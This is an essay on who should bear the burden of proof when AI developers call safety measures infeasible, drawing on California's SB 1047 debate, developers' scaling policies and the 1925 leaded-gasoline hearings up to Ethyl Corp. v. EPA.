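# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI developers say a safety measure is infeasible

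## What developers claim, and what it would mean to prove it

An infeasibility claim is a regulated firm's statement that a safety measure cannot be done, cannot be done in time, or costs too much to require. In the 1920s, the makers of leaded gasoline told American officials that they had no substitute for it. AI developers and their trade associations now make infeasibility claims about laws on the most capable AI models. Some of these claims are true, but often nobody outside the firm can tell which. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

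In February, Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Part of the explanation concerned the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, has described security standards against such theft. One of them, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattack. Anthropic quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community."

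Anthropic was explaining its own policy, and no regulator had ordered it to reach SL5. But suppose a regulator did order a developer to reach SL5 within two years, and the developer replied that nobody could. Engineers testify on both sides, but nobody can point to a working SL5 facility or show that two years of effort with government help would fall short. The regulator is still unsure when the hearing ends. Given the same testimony, the order stands if the developer had to prove SL5 impossible and falls if the regulator had to prove it possible.

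### Burdens and standards

Lawyers split the burden of proof into two duties. One is the burden of production, the duty to present evidence; a party that has this burden and presents none loses the point. A developer with this burden would need more than one sentence from RAND. It would have to present its network designs, the attacks it cannot stop, its suppliers' quotations, and its requests to the government with any replies. A regulator with the same burden would have to describe the inside of facilities it may never have entered.

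The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence leaves too much doubt. The standard of proof determines how much doubt is too much. In most civil cases in American courts, the party must show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. Some civil cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard with no agreed probability.

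Who bears the burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is higher. Let *p* be the probability the regulator assigns to SL5 being out of reach by the deadline, and let *t* be the standard of proof. If the developer has the burden of persuasion, it wins only if *p* exceeds *t*. If the regulator has the burden, it must show feasibility to the same standard, so 1 − *p* must exceed *t*, and the developer wins whenever *p* is at least 1 − *t*. With *t* at 0.5, the two rules differ only when *p* is exactly 0.5. With *t* at 0.75, they lead to opposite outcomes for every *p* from 0.25 to 0.75, and an honest estimate about an untried technology will often fall in that range.

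In 2024, California debated the standard of proof for AI safety, though few people described it that way, over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Until amendments in August replaced the phrase with a duty to take "reasonable care", the bill would have required developers of very large models to give "reasonable assurance" that the models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. In May, the Software and Information Industry Association and nine other business groups protested that the certainty the bill demanded was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain" (SIIA, 2024). A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute went further and described the bill as demanding a guarantee against misuse. By early August, before the change to "reasonable care", the text said that reasonable assurance did not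 mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Mozilla and the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected that this was open-ended (Mozilla, 2024). Their letter compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot assure anyone that no customer will type a ransom note with it. That comparison is a fair objection to requiring a guarantee but a much weaker one to requiring reasonable precautions, so a good part of the alleged impossibility came from how each reader interpreted the bill's standard.

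### Whether the harm is real, and whether the remedy is feasible

NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, gave Newsom two reasons to veto the bill. It argued that the harms were "theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, and that the bill would bring "burdensome compliance costs." The first claim is about the harm and the second is about the remedy, so each needs its own evidence. A regulator who treats them as one claim may ask critics to prove injury when the firm has offered no evidence about costs beyond calling them burdensome.

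Anthropic's account of its own experience shows that a safeguard can be feasible even when the harm it addresses is uncertain. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, in part because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. In May 2025, Anthropic nonetheless switched on the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous content. It reports that it did so alone and "at reasonable costs."

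In an analysis of SB 53, a later California bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence might "make mitigation impossible." That warning is a reason to think hard about who must prove harm, but it has no bearing on whether a given safeguard works or what it costs.

The advocacy group Encode kept the questions separate when it listed the arguments it expected against New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI. It cited warnings from expert panels and from OpenAI in response to the argument that the risks were too speculative. It replied to the argument that the bill was too vague to comply with by saying that "unreasonable risk" is a familiar standard in other fields of law. Encode was campaigning for the bill and worded its opponents' arguments itself, but it was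 right to separate them.

Claims about whether a measure is feasible also get mixed up with claims about whether it is desirable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues in the same sentence that AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. These reasons all concern whether a pause is desirable. He had addressed feasibility in an essay two months earlier, where he raised the difficulty of verifying that other governments comply.

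### Four kinds of claim

A technical claim is that no known method achieves the required result. RAND's conclusion about SL5 is one, although its second half suggests that what is missing may be government help. An objection to SB 1047 was more purely technical. As the bill stood in early June 2024, a developer was exempt from most of its duties if it determined, before training a model, that the model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer has to train a model to test it, and called the result a "perpetual catch-22." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that this put developers in an impossible position, and proposed removing the exemption. That would have gained the industry little, because every developer of a covered model would then have had to assess the model's risks.

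The committee found a second technical problem on its own. The bill left the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it (trained it further) with 3 × 10^25 computing operations, nearly a third of the 10^26 that brought a model under the bill. Yet OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures. The committee questioned whether a developer could vouch for a model while others retrained it up to the 3 × 10^25 threshold: "It is not clear that this is possible." An official who dismissed every technical claim as a bluff would have left both defects in the bill.

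A developer making an economic claim concedes that a method exists but argues that its cost would be disproportionate or ruinous. In letters quoted by Local News Matters, Google wrote that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment," and Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation." These are predictions about investment, and they don't include the cost of any safeguard. In their May letter, SIIA and its allies estimated that penalties could reach "many millions" and that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, but they gave no figure for the cost of compliance, which is what an economic claim depends on.

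A developer can say that a safety measure has a large cost without claiming that it is infeasible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in September 2026 that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs" (a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). But he added that slower progress would be "well worth this cost" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A firm that objected to a measure because of its costs would have to show what they are and why the benefit does not justify them.

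In a competitive claim, a firm says it could adopt a measure but cannot do so alone because its rivals would not. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates what the company will do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its stated reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

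Other developers hold much the same view. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 leading developers were converging on the belief that progress might soon require a slowdown and that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. A writer in Lawfare quoted one market-leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too, and added that doubts about antitrust law discourage rivals from cooperating on safety.

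A firm that says it can't adopt a safety measure unless its rivals do has admitted that the measure can be done, and a law that also binds those rivals removes that part of the objection. The rest depends on facts about the rivals, some of which Anthropic's policy lists in an appendix. If the company has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make that argument, it commits to matching their precautions, again with delay if necessary. A regulator could ask for the evidence on either point.

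Developers disagree about which safety measures a company can take alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals did, but said that common limits on the rate of progress need coordination and, in some forms, government support. Altman also welcomed a federal framework, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". That claim is harder to answer with a national law, which would not bind the foreign rivals Meta has in mind, so it depends on how large the lead is and how long a review would take.

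A timing claim is a technical claim that a measure may become possible, but not by the deadline. In 2024 Meta told Wiener that SB 1047 would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing he had in mind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Outside the industry, House Science Committee Democrats made a similar point, writing to California's Assembly speaker that standards, benchmarks and evaluations for AI safety were "significantly underdeveloped." The business groups behind the May letter wanted the state to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had finished its own work.

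Claims of this kind become outdated, and a firm that repeats one two years later should have to prove it again. Meta's claim has held up only in part. In February 2026, Anthropic still judged the science of evaluation too immature to give "dispositive answers" about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. But by then Anthropic was running such tests and acting on the results despite the uncertainty, which is closer to what a standard of reasonable assurance requires.

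Some objections can be assessed without engineering evidence. According to a protest letter that the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) drafted for its supporters, GitHub, Mozilla and others argued in July 2026 that an amendment to California's AI Transparency Act conflicted with the principles of open-source licences. The Conservancy disputes this argument. A lawyer can test it by comparing the licence with the statute, and a legislature can fix a real conflict by changing a sentence.

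### Objections to particular measures

Many of the developers who make these claims also ask for binding rules. In September 2026, OpenAI urged Congress to legislate before it adjourned. The company wanted common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and mandatory evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's November essay, which rejects a pause, sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He adds that federal law should be mainly a floor and that compliance should not shield a company from liability, in a passage reproduced in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

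Developers disagree about the specifics of regulation. Pielemeier and colleagues compared five large developers and found that Anthropic favours an agency that could block a dangerous release. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to a body funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Meta rejects any review before release. A regulator who hears that regulation is infeasible should therefore ask which measure the speaker means.

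### Restating a claim so that someone can test it

In May 2024, ten business groups called the requirements of SB 1047 "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible." Nobody can check that claim, because it combines complaints about drafting, cost and engineering and covers dozens of duties at once. A testable version has to name the measure, the performance level, the date, the size of firm and the cost ceiling.

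The bill's "full shutdown" duty is a good test case because it caused what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "constant consternation" among open-source developers, who publish their model weights for anyone to download. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that these developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and could face liability for "downstream uses over which they have no control."

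The bill in print defined full shutdown as stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on any computer held by its developer or by anyone who operates a computing cluster. It excepted copies held under certain non-negotiated licences, in wording the Chamber found needlessly hard to interpret. The definition and the dispute over it involve at least three different tasks: stopping copies on the developer's own machines, stopping copies that customers run in someone else's data centre, and stopping copies that strangers have downloaded to their own machines. The Chamber's phrase "no control" best fits the last of these.

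The performance level was one word. Under the bill, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained, a developer had to be able to "promptly" shut down the copies it controlled. A test needs a number, say every running copy within 24 hours. The date comes from the bill, since the duty applied before training began. So does the size of firm: only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power fell under the bill, which takes start-ups with small budgets out of the argument. The opponents named no cost ceiling. One percent of the computing bill, or $1 million for a model at the threshold, will do as an illustration. The restated claim then reads:

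> A developer will spend $100 million on computing power to train a model and then publish its weights. On the day training begins, there is no known way for the developer to later shut down every copy that strangers run on their own machines within 24 hours and for $1 million or less.

Limiting a claim of infeasibility to "known" methods keeps the burden of proof from being impossible to meet, since no firm can prove that a method will never exist. A developer can show which methods it looked for, which it tried and how each one failed, and critics can refute the claim with a single working example.

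In this form the claim looks strong, and the committee changed the measure rather than try to refute it. Its amendments limited full shutdown to the training of a model, the model itself and the derivatives "controlled by a developer", and let developers build the off switch into the hardware instead of the model. To call the amended measure infeasible, a developer would have to claim that a company with $100 million to spend on computing cannot switch off its own servers within a day. It could still claim that, but it would need to explain why.

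Two months later, CalChamber (2024), the same chamber of commerce, still described the bill's standards as "at times infeasible" and objected to a "kill switch." By then its complaint about the switch concerned the operators of computing clusters, who would have had to be able to cut off a customer's training run. This claim is about a cloud company interrupting service to a paying client, so the earlier answer about downloaded copies does not apply, and each part of the claim has to be specified again.

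## What happened when critics of leaded gasoline had to prove harm

In 1925 the makers of leaded gasoline told American health officials that nobody had shown the fuel to harm the public and that nothing else could do its job. A committee of experts spent seven months studying whether the fuel was harmful, but nobody put the claim that it was irreplaceable in a testable form. The fuel went back on sale in 1926. By 1985 American drivers had burned more than six million tons of lead, according to an estimate in Nriagu (1998), *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*.

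### From the laboratory to the refinery deaths

An engine gets more work from gasoline when the piston compresses the fuel and air more before the spark. With the gasoline of the 1910s, higher compression made the mixture burn far too fast, which drivers heard as a knock. From 1916 Charles Kettering, who led research at General Motors, and Thomas Midgley, who ran the work on fuels, looked for an additive that would prevent knock. On December 9, 1921, researchers at their laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon of gasoline worked. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, a history that draws on company archives, reports that lead was neither the only additive they had found nor technically the best, but that a penny's worth treated a gallon. Midgley calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make about $36 million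 a year.

In December 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to the chairman of General Motors to ask about the danger of leaded gasoline to public health. Midgley replied that the company had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken," but he was confident that the average street would hold too little lead to detect, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The first sale followed in February 1923, at a filling station in Dayton. General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, under a contract that gave the company control over the results and the timing of their release.

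In October 1924, men making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Others had already died at plants in Dayton and in Deepwater, New Jersey, but nobody outside the companies had connected the cases. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines published its animal study on October 31 and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote." Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect in them.

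General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the lead additive. On May 5, 1925, the company suspended distribution. By then everyone accepted that the concentrated additive could kill the workers who made it, but it was still unclear whether the diluted fuel and its exhaust would harm drivers, garage workers and people in the street.

### One day in May 1925

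Cumming called a conference in Washington for May 20. He opened it by explaining that he had no power over the product. No federal law let his agency control such substances, he said, "even should it be determined that they are injurious to public health" (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question*, 1925).

The industry's main medical speaker was Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate the deaths. Kehoe promised that if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public, the company would stop selling leaded gasoline "from that moment." Until then, he argued, a material so useful for saving fuel should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions." Frank Howard of Standard Oil agreed that only "proofs of the fact" should stop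 the product.

Alan Loeb, who has written about the episode, calls this position the Kehoe rule. It held that leaded gasoline should stay on sale until somebody showed actual harm. The rule gave critics both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. It also let the seller decide whether they had met those burdens, since no agency could enforce the promise to stop. Because the fuel was off the market in most of the country that day, Kehoe was asking to put it back before anyone had settled whether it was harmful. Later in the day he said that he did not regard his own examinations of exposed men as "conclusive in any way."

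Several doctors said leaded gasoline should be proved safe before it was sold. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all the country's gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and said somebody must first prove this was not poisonous. M. de M. Touart, whose hospital had treated poisoned refinery workers, said the fuel was "under suspicion" and the public should not get it until someone had "conclusively shown that it is not poisonous." Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, wanted to keep any possibly dangerous new chemical out of retail use "until proof of its harmlessness had been shown beyond doubt." Yet Emerson had opened the same speech by saying that officials could not justify action until the findings were "reasonably conclusive." On that view, only the company's goodwill would keep the fuel off the market until then.

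Both sides asked for near certainty. If "conclusively" means with a probability of 0.95, the fuel stays on sale under the Kehoe rule unless the probability of harm is above 0.95, and stays off sale under Touart's rule unless that probability is below 0.05. An honest estimate in 1925 would have fallen between 0.05 and 0.95, so the choice of rule decided the outcome.

David Edsall, a Harvard dean with long experience of lead poisoning, avoided that trap by treating the existence of a hazard and its size as separate questions. He said a century of observation had shown that lead dust harms some of the people who work around it, and the studies presented that day had found lead dust. He concluded that there was a hazard and that only long and careful study could show how large it was.

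The companies had some evidence. Henry Vaughan, a Detroit health official, interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the additive for an average of more than 11 months. Nine had been ill, but none of the illnesses seemed to come from the gasoline. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio surveyed the health commissioners of 13 cities, and the 11 who answered reported no injuries. He argued that more than two years of sales "should have sufficed to bring out some mishaps." Needleman and Gee point out that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, gave a better reason to doubt the survey. He said that not one practising doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case of lead poisoning from inhaled tetraethyl lead. If Henderson was right, Ohio's health officers would have heard of no injuries even if the fuel was harmful.

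### "No good grounds"

The conference lasted less than seven hours. It ended with a resolution that Cumming should appoint seven experts, pay for their investigation entirely from public funds, and get an answer by January 1 if possible.

The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes a study that was careful given its deadline. Government physicians examined 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers in southwestern Ohio, where some garages had used leaded gasoline since 1923. The examiners did not know who had used which fuel. They also examined 61 men from two plants with heavy lead dust to check that their methods could detect lead poisoning. The 77 drivers who used leaded gasoline had no more lead in their bodies than the 36 who used ordinary gasoline. Garage workers and fuel handlers who worked with leaded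 gasoline had somewhat more lead, and more of the speckled red blood cells that suggest lead absorption, but no symptoms of poisoning. Typical exposure was about two years.

The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline," provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It warned that this might change, because it had studied few men, their exposure had been short, and widespread use might create conditions unlike those in the study. It added that even slight storage of lead in the body might, over a longer period, cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character" in susceptible people. All 252 subjects were adult men, so the study had no data on children, who later turned out to be the most vulnerable.

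Part of the committee's reasoning also relied on a laboratory test by the manufacturer, Ethyl. Kovarik reports that one member used the test, which suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine, to estimate how much lead the public would breathe. When independent researchers finally measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than he had estimated.

The committee insisted that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue it. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice. Nriagu quotes his argument that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, further studies should go on "at the expense of the industry most concerned." Sales resumed in June 1926.

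Over the next decade officials began to treat the lack of grounds for a ban as proof that the fuel was safe. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the fuel, which it described as "entirely safe" to the health of motorists and the public. In 1959 the Public Health Service appointed a committee to consider a proposal to raise the lead limit from three to four cubic centimetres a gallon. Its members prepared by reviewing the 1925 proceedings and the 1926 report, according to their letter to the Surgeon General (US Public Health Service, 1959), so the evidence still included the two-year exposures in Ohio from more than thirty years earlier.

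### The claim that nothing else would work

Six weeks before the conference, Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" that could stop engine knock. He said nobody could justify abandoning it unless its manufacture carried "a grave and inescapable hazard." He used a claim about feasibility to raise the amount of harm critics had to prove. A modest suspicion of harm may be enough to make people switch to a substitute, but if there isn't one, even a serious hazard may be worth bearing.

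Midgley had written something quite different in a 1922 paper for the Society of Automotive Engineers. He stated that chemists had "known for some time" that alcohol, benzene and similar compounds reduced knock, and he acknowledged the "extensive use" of alcohol as a motor fuel abroad. Kovarik, who compared the two statements, also found a letter that Howard of Standard Oil sent to Kettering in September 1925, four months after the conference. Howard described blends of gasoline and benzol, the commercial name for benzene, as "equal or superior" to Ethyl gasoline in knock rating. He wrote that his company's benzol blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it.

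According to the US Public Health Service's transcript, Howard told the conference that these blends made up 70 percent of the gasoline sold in Baltimore in 1923, and he listed several brands. He brought them up because benzene is itself a cumulative poison, and he wanted to know whether ten years of it in motor fuel had made anyone in Baltimore ill. The city's health official replied, "We have not investigated it." The chairman moved on to the next topic. Midgley had said that no alternative was available, but nobody asked why a fuel with most of a city's market did not count as one.

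Kettering chose his words more carefully than Midgley. He told the conference that alcohols and benzene-like compounds did allow high compression without knock, but that his team could not get the same result "in the great volume of fuel" that refiners made from ordinary petroleum. As Kovarik observes, nobody asked him why not, or why refiners could not blend those compounds into the ordinary fuel.

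There was a respectable economic argument for lead, which cost a penny a gallon. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol, and he praised the fuel there. But he put the cost of making alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, and he thought benzene from coal could meet only about 20 percent of the country's fuel needs, according to a panel by Kovarik in Needleman and Gee's chapter.

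These figures deserved consideration, but they did not show that lead was the only choice. In the half-and-half blends common in Baltimore, Midgley's quantity of benzene would have treated about two-fifths of the country's gasoline. Alcohol stopped knock in blends of 10 to 20 percent, so at Midgley's price the alcohol in a gallon of the weaker blend would have cost 20 cents. In August 1925 the Ford Motor Company told a member of Cumming's committee that producers could reportedly make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon, which would have cut that cost to one or two cents. The two estimates were for alcohol from different sources and may both have been right. A hearing could have clarified this, but the New York World reported that the conference had planned to hear from people with rival additives and decided at the last minute that the subject was outside its scope.

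Critics also failed to press the point. Alice Hamilton, a physician, asked the industry's chemists to look for something else, and she cited a precedent. During the First World War, a solvent in the coating on British aircraft had poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12. Members of Parliament questioned the government after each death, and in 1917, while the country was desperate for planes, the government announced a substitute. According to a colleague's unpublished memoir, Hamilton told Kettering in a corridor that there were "thousands of things better than lead," and he offered to double her salary if she could name one. She replied that she would not work for him. Kettering's own laboratory had spent five years compiling a list of alternatives.

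The claim survived for decades, even among people with no reason to protect the industry. Kovarik cites a 1986 lead toxicology textbook that said "no cost-effective alternatives to lead as an anti-knock additive have been discovered." In 1989, David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, historians who have documented the industry's conduct, credited the additive with making the modern car possible. By 1986, federal limits had cut the lead in American gasoline by more than 98 percent from its 1970 level. The textbook's sentence may be defensible if it means that no other additive was as cheap, since refiners can also raise octane by processing the oil differently. But a regulator needs to know whether cars can run without lead, and by 1986 most of the gasoline Americans bought was unleaded.

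### Why nobody could prove harm

After 1926, critics had to make their case from research that the industry largely paid for. Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont gave $130,000 to start the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati, and Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, ran it. Nriagu writes that the industry financed most of Kehoe's work and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead. According to Kovarik, after Randolph Byers reported in 1943 that children who had recovered from lead poisoning had behaviour problems, lead industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it.

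The next problem was that everyone had lead in their body, and independent funding would not have solved it. A study of harm compares exposed people with unexposed people. If the comparison group has also absorbed lead, the difference between the groups shrinks, and it can disappear even though both groups are being harmed.

This problem had already come up in 1925. Kehoe took his comparison group from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, because nobody sold leaded gasoline there, and he screened out men who had worked with lead. To his surprise, the comparison group excreted as much lead as the exposed men did. Aub said the normal people he had tested excreted none, and Edsall said the study must contain a technical error. The government's chemists then found lead in their own comparison groups, including staff at a laboratory in Washington.

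Kehoe concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics said that his subjects were contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) points out that the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Meanwhile, leaded gasoline was spreading to nearly every filling station in the United States, so an unexposed comparison group became harder to find each year.

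Kehoe's definition of harm was the third obstacle. He recognised lead poisoning only when a physician could find clinical signs of it, and in 1966 he testified that doctors had not seen it begin in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Damage too slight for a doctor to notice therefore did not count against the product. Edsall had warned in 1925 that many more people would suffer vague ill health than the colic or paralysis that doctors associated with lead. Between 1972 and the early 1990s, federal health officials lowered their threshold for lead poisoning in children from 40 micrograms per decilitre of blood to 10.

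Arguing against reversing the burden of proof, J. F. Cole, a defender of lead, wrote in a 1975 commentary that Nriagu quotes that one can never be certain any substance is "absolutely safe," and that people who demand proof of safety do not say what would count as proof. This is a fair objection to Touart and Emerson, who asked for proof beyond doubt. But a company could have met a requirement to run a longer study that included children before expanding sales, so the objection doesn't apply to that requirement.

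According to Nriagu, the lead in gasoline had reached more than 270,000 tons a year in the United States and 350,000 tons worldwide by the early 1970s. Kovarik gives a lower American peak of about 200,000 tons in 1973. Both American figures are at least four times the 50,000 tons that worried Aub.

### Patterson and the missing baseline

The first effective challenge came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to date the Earth from the lead that uranium produces as it decays, but stray lead from his chemicals, the laboratory air and his own hair kept spoiling his measurements. He built an ultra-clean laboratory to keep it out, and he realised that other scientists, working without such precautions, had been mistaking contamination for natural lead.

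In a 1965 paper, Patterson used geochemical evidence to estimate how much lead people would carry if nobody had ever mined or burned it. He concluded that the typical American carried at least 100 times that amount. He estimated that air naturally contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, while city air contained more than 1 microgram, roughly 2,000 times as much. Kehoe had shown that lead was common and inferred that it was harmless. Patterson replied that a level could be typical without being natural, and that nobody had compared modern Americans with people who were free of industrial lead.

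Patterson's measurements did not show that anyone was ill. He inferred that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult," which went further than his evidence in 1965. But he had refuted the industry's main defence, and others could now ask what that much lead was doing to people. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended that the journal print the article so that readers could see its faults. Patterson later told Needleman that men from Ethyl had tried to buy his cooperation with research funds. He said that he then lost long-standing contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that trustees of his university tried to get him fired.

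The two men testified a week apart in June 1966, before a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie. Surgeon General William Stewart had already told the senators about evidence that low doses might harm children and pregnant women. Muskie asked Kehoe whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of outright poisoning. Kehoe said that few people would be as certain as he was, but that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive." When Muskie asked whether it would be desirable to find a substitute for lead, Kehoe answered that there was no evidence of a danger, so he did not have to discuss alternatives as long as nobody had proved harm.

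Kehoe also testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased in three decades, even though traffic had. Needleman notes that more of the early samples came from industrial sites, which may explain the result. Patterson told the senators that a national monitoring network had found an increase in Cincinnati. When Muskie asked whether it made sense to distinguish natural levels of lead from typical ones, Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He also criticised the Public Health Service for working with the lead industry to decide whether lead was dangerous.

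The industry kept much of its influence over the evidence for several more years. A federally funded National Academy of Sciences committee on airborne lead left Patterson out and had employees of lead additive companies draft parts of its report. In 1972 the committee reported no conclusive evidence that airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised blood lead levels.

### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

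Scientists had not settled whether leaded gasoline was harmful when Congress changed the legal test for restricting it. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." In 1973 the agency found that lead from cars posed "a significant risk of harm," especially to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in steps over five years.

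Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued, arguing that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm and that the EPA had to show what lead from gasoline did by itself, apart from lead in food and old paint. This reading of the statute was close to the Kehoe rule, and it set a standard that was nearly impossible to meet because lead in the blood is the same whatever its source. Two of the three judges who first heard the case sided with the companies in December 1974. The third, J. Skelly Wright, objected that his colleagues were substituting their own judgment for the agency's (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

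The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four, with Wright now writing for the majority. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), he reasoned that a hurricane endangers a town even if it does no damage there. A law against endangerment is therefore precautionary and lets an agency act before harm occurs. The EPA could also consider what gasoline added to the lead people already got from other sources. The majority and the dissenters were "totally at odds" on every major issue, according to a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter (2011).

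The EPA still had to justify its rule, and the court did not make Ethyl prove that lead was safe. But the EPA had to show only a significant risk, not an injury, and the judges asked only whether its conclusion had a rational basis in the evidence. The US Supreme Court also limited agencies in 1980, when it held in a case about benzene that the government must find a significant risk before it sets a workplace safety standard.

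Car makers' interests had changed as well as the burden of proof. They were about to fit catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel, and a separate federal rule required filling stations to offer it. Gasoline would have lost much of its lead even if Ethyl had won in court.

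The clearest evidence of how much lead people had absorbed from leaded gasoline came after they stopped burning it. Needleman reports that the average lead level in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the 1990s. Nobody could have obtained this evidence under the Kehoe rule, because the rule kept leaded gasoline on sale until critics proved harm, and the evidence required removing it first.

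### What the lead case can and cannot show about AI

The lead case shows how the burden of proof can shape the evidence people later rely on. Once critics had to prove harm, the companies had no reason to look for it, and they funded most of the researchers who could have looked. A similar promise from an AI developer to withdraw a model as soon as someone shows it is dangerous would offer little protection if the developer also controlled access to the model, chose the tests and defined the danger. A regulator can check whether those conditions hold without assuming that AI resembles lead in any other way.

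But leaded gasoline is one case, and people retell it because the critics turned out to be right. Nriagu, who is critical of the Kehoe rule, accepts that the rule would have looked wise if the health risk had proved negligible. This case cannot show how often such a rule fails, because that would also require counting the products that alarmed experts and then did no harm.

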